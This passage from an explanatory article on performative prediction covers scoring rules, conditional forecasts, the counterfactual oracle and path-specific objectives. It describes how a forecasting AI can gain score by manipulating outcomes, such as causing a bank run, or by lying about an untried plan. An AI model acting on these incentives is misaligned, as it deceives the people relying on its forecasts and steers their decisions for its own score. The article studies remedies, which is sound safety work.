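Oesterheld and colleagues make the gap as small as they like with a rule for which $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$. The fraction is then $1/K$ everywhere. With $K = 20$, the best forecast for the coin is 76.25% and the true chance is 75.25%. But accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. A small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as much at 75% as at 25%. A forecaster trained this way might neglect low probabilities almost entirely. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such small errors has a similar imbalance.

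This rule also rewards higher probabilities, so it doesn't remove the incentive to choose among outcomes. In the bank example with $K = 20$, the best-scoring forecast is about 95%, and it causes a run with a probability of about 93%. The mirror image of the rule would favor the low forecast.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random responses with five outcomes under a version of squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the distance for a forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. The responses were random and linear, so we can't infer from this average how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

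*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

### Forecasts for each response

A forecaster can also state what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast of Covid-19 cases is high, which keeps cases low. No single forecast can be right, because a low forecast would lead to no distancing and many cases. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects cases only through that decision.

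Ordinary scoring can still reward a forecaster for lying about the option that nobody takes. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of success with plan A and 25% with plan B, and the company picks the plan with the better forecast. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster gives plan A only a 20% chance, the company picks plan B, and the expected error is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The lie improves the forecaster's score but leaves the company with the worse plan, and nobody discovers it because plan A is never tried.

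One remedy that Boeken and colleagues discuss is to pay the forecaster according to the company's success. Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. With this correction, an honest forecast has an expected error of zero however unpredictable the outcome is. Lying about plan A then doesn't reduce the forecaster's expected error, but it doesn't increase it either unless the company sometimes tries the plan that looks worse. For the responsive coin, the honest forecast of 75% would now beat 83.3%, which has a corrected error of 0.0044. The correction has to be estimated from at least two outcomes of the same kind under the same forecast, which are available for daily traffic but not for the possible collapse of one particular bank.

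### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI oracles* (2017), proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to stop a forecast from influencing the outcome used to score it. A random device sometimes withholds the answer from everyone, and the system gets a score only in those cases. If the device withholds one answer in 100, people can read and use the other 99, but nothing they do in response affects the score.

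The oracle therefore has no reason to cause a bank run. It learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. But it gets feedback on only a small share of its answers, and the people in charge must do without an answer whenever the device withholds it, even if the question is urgent. And if they later choose between oracles by how well the published answers turned out, they bring the incentive back.

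A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it is useful only for some tasks. It suits a collision warning, because the driver needs to know what will happen without braking. The drivers leaving the concert, however, need a forecast that takes their own response into account. The oracle would forecast 14 minutes for the country road every night, which is the forecast that caused the jam.

### Losing helpful influence

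Other remedies can also remove influence that people want. If a collision-warning system is rewarded for avoided crashes, a path-specific objective that ignores gains through the driver's braking would remove its incentive to warn the driver. Similarly, a tutoring program has no incentive to teach if it can't gain from changing what a student knows.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt limit this loss by choosing which variable to protect. For example, they let the recommender build loyalty. The choice is harder when good and bad influence pass through the same variable. A good argument and a misleading one can both change a reader's political opinions, and a path-specific objective that protects those opinions rewards neither change. Under MONA, the overseer can reward the good argument, but only if they can tell the two apart before seeing their effects.
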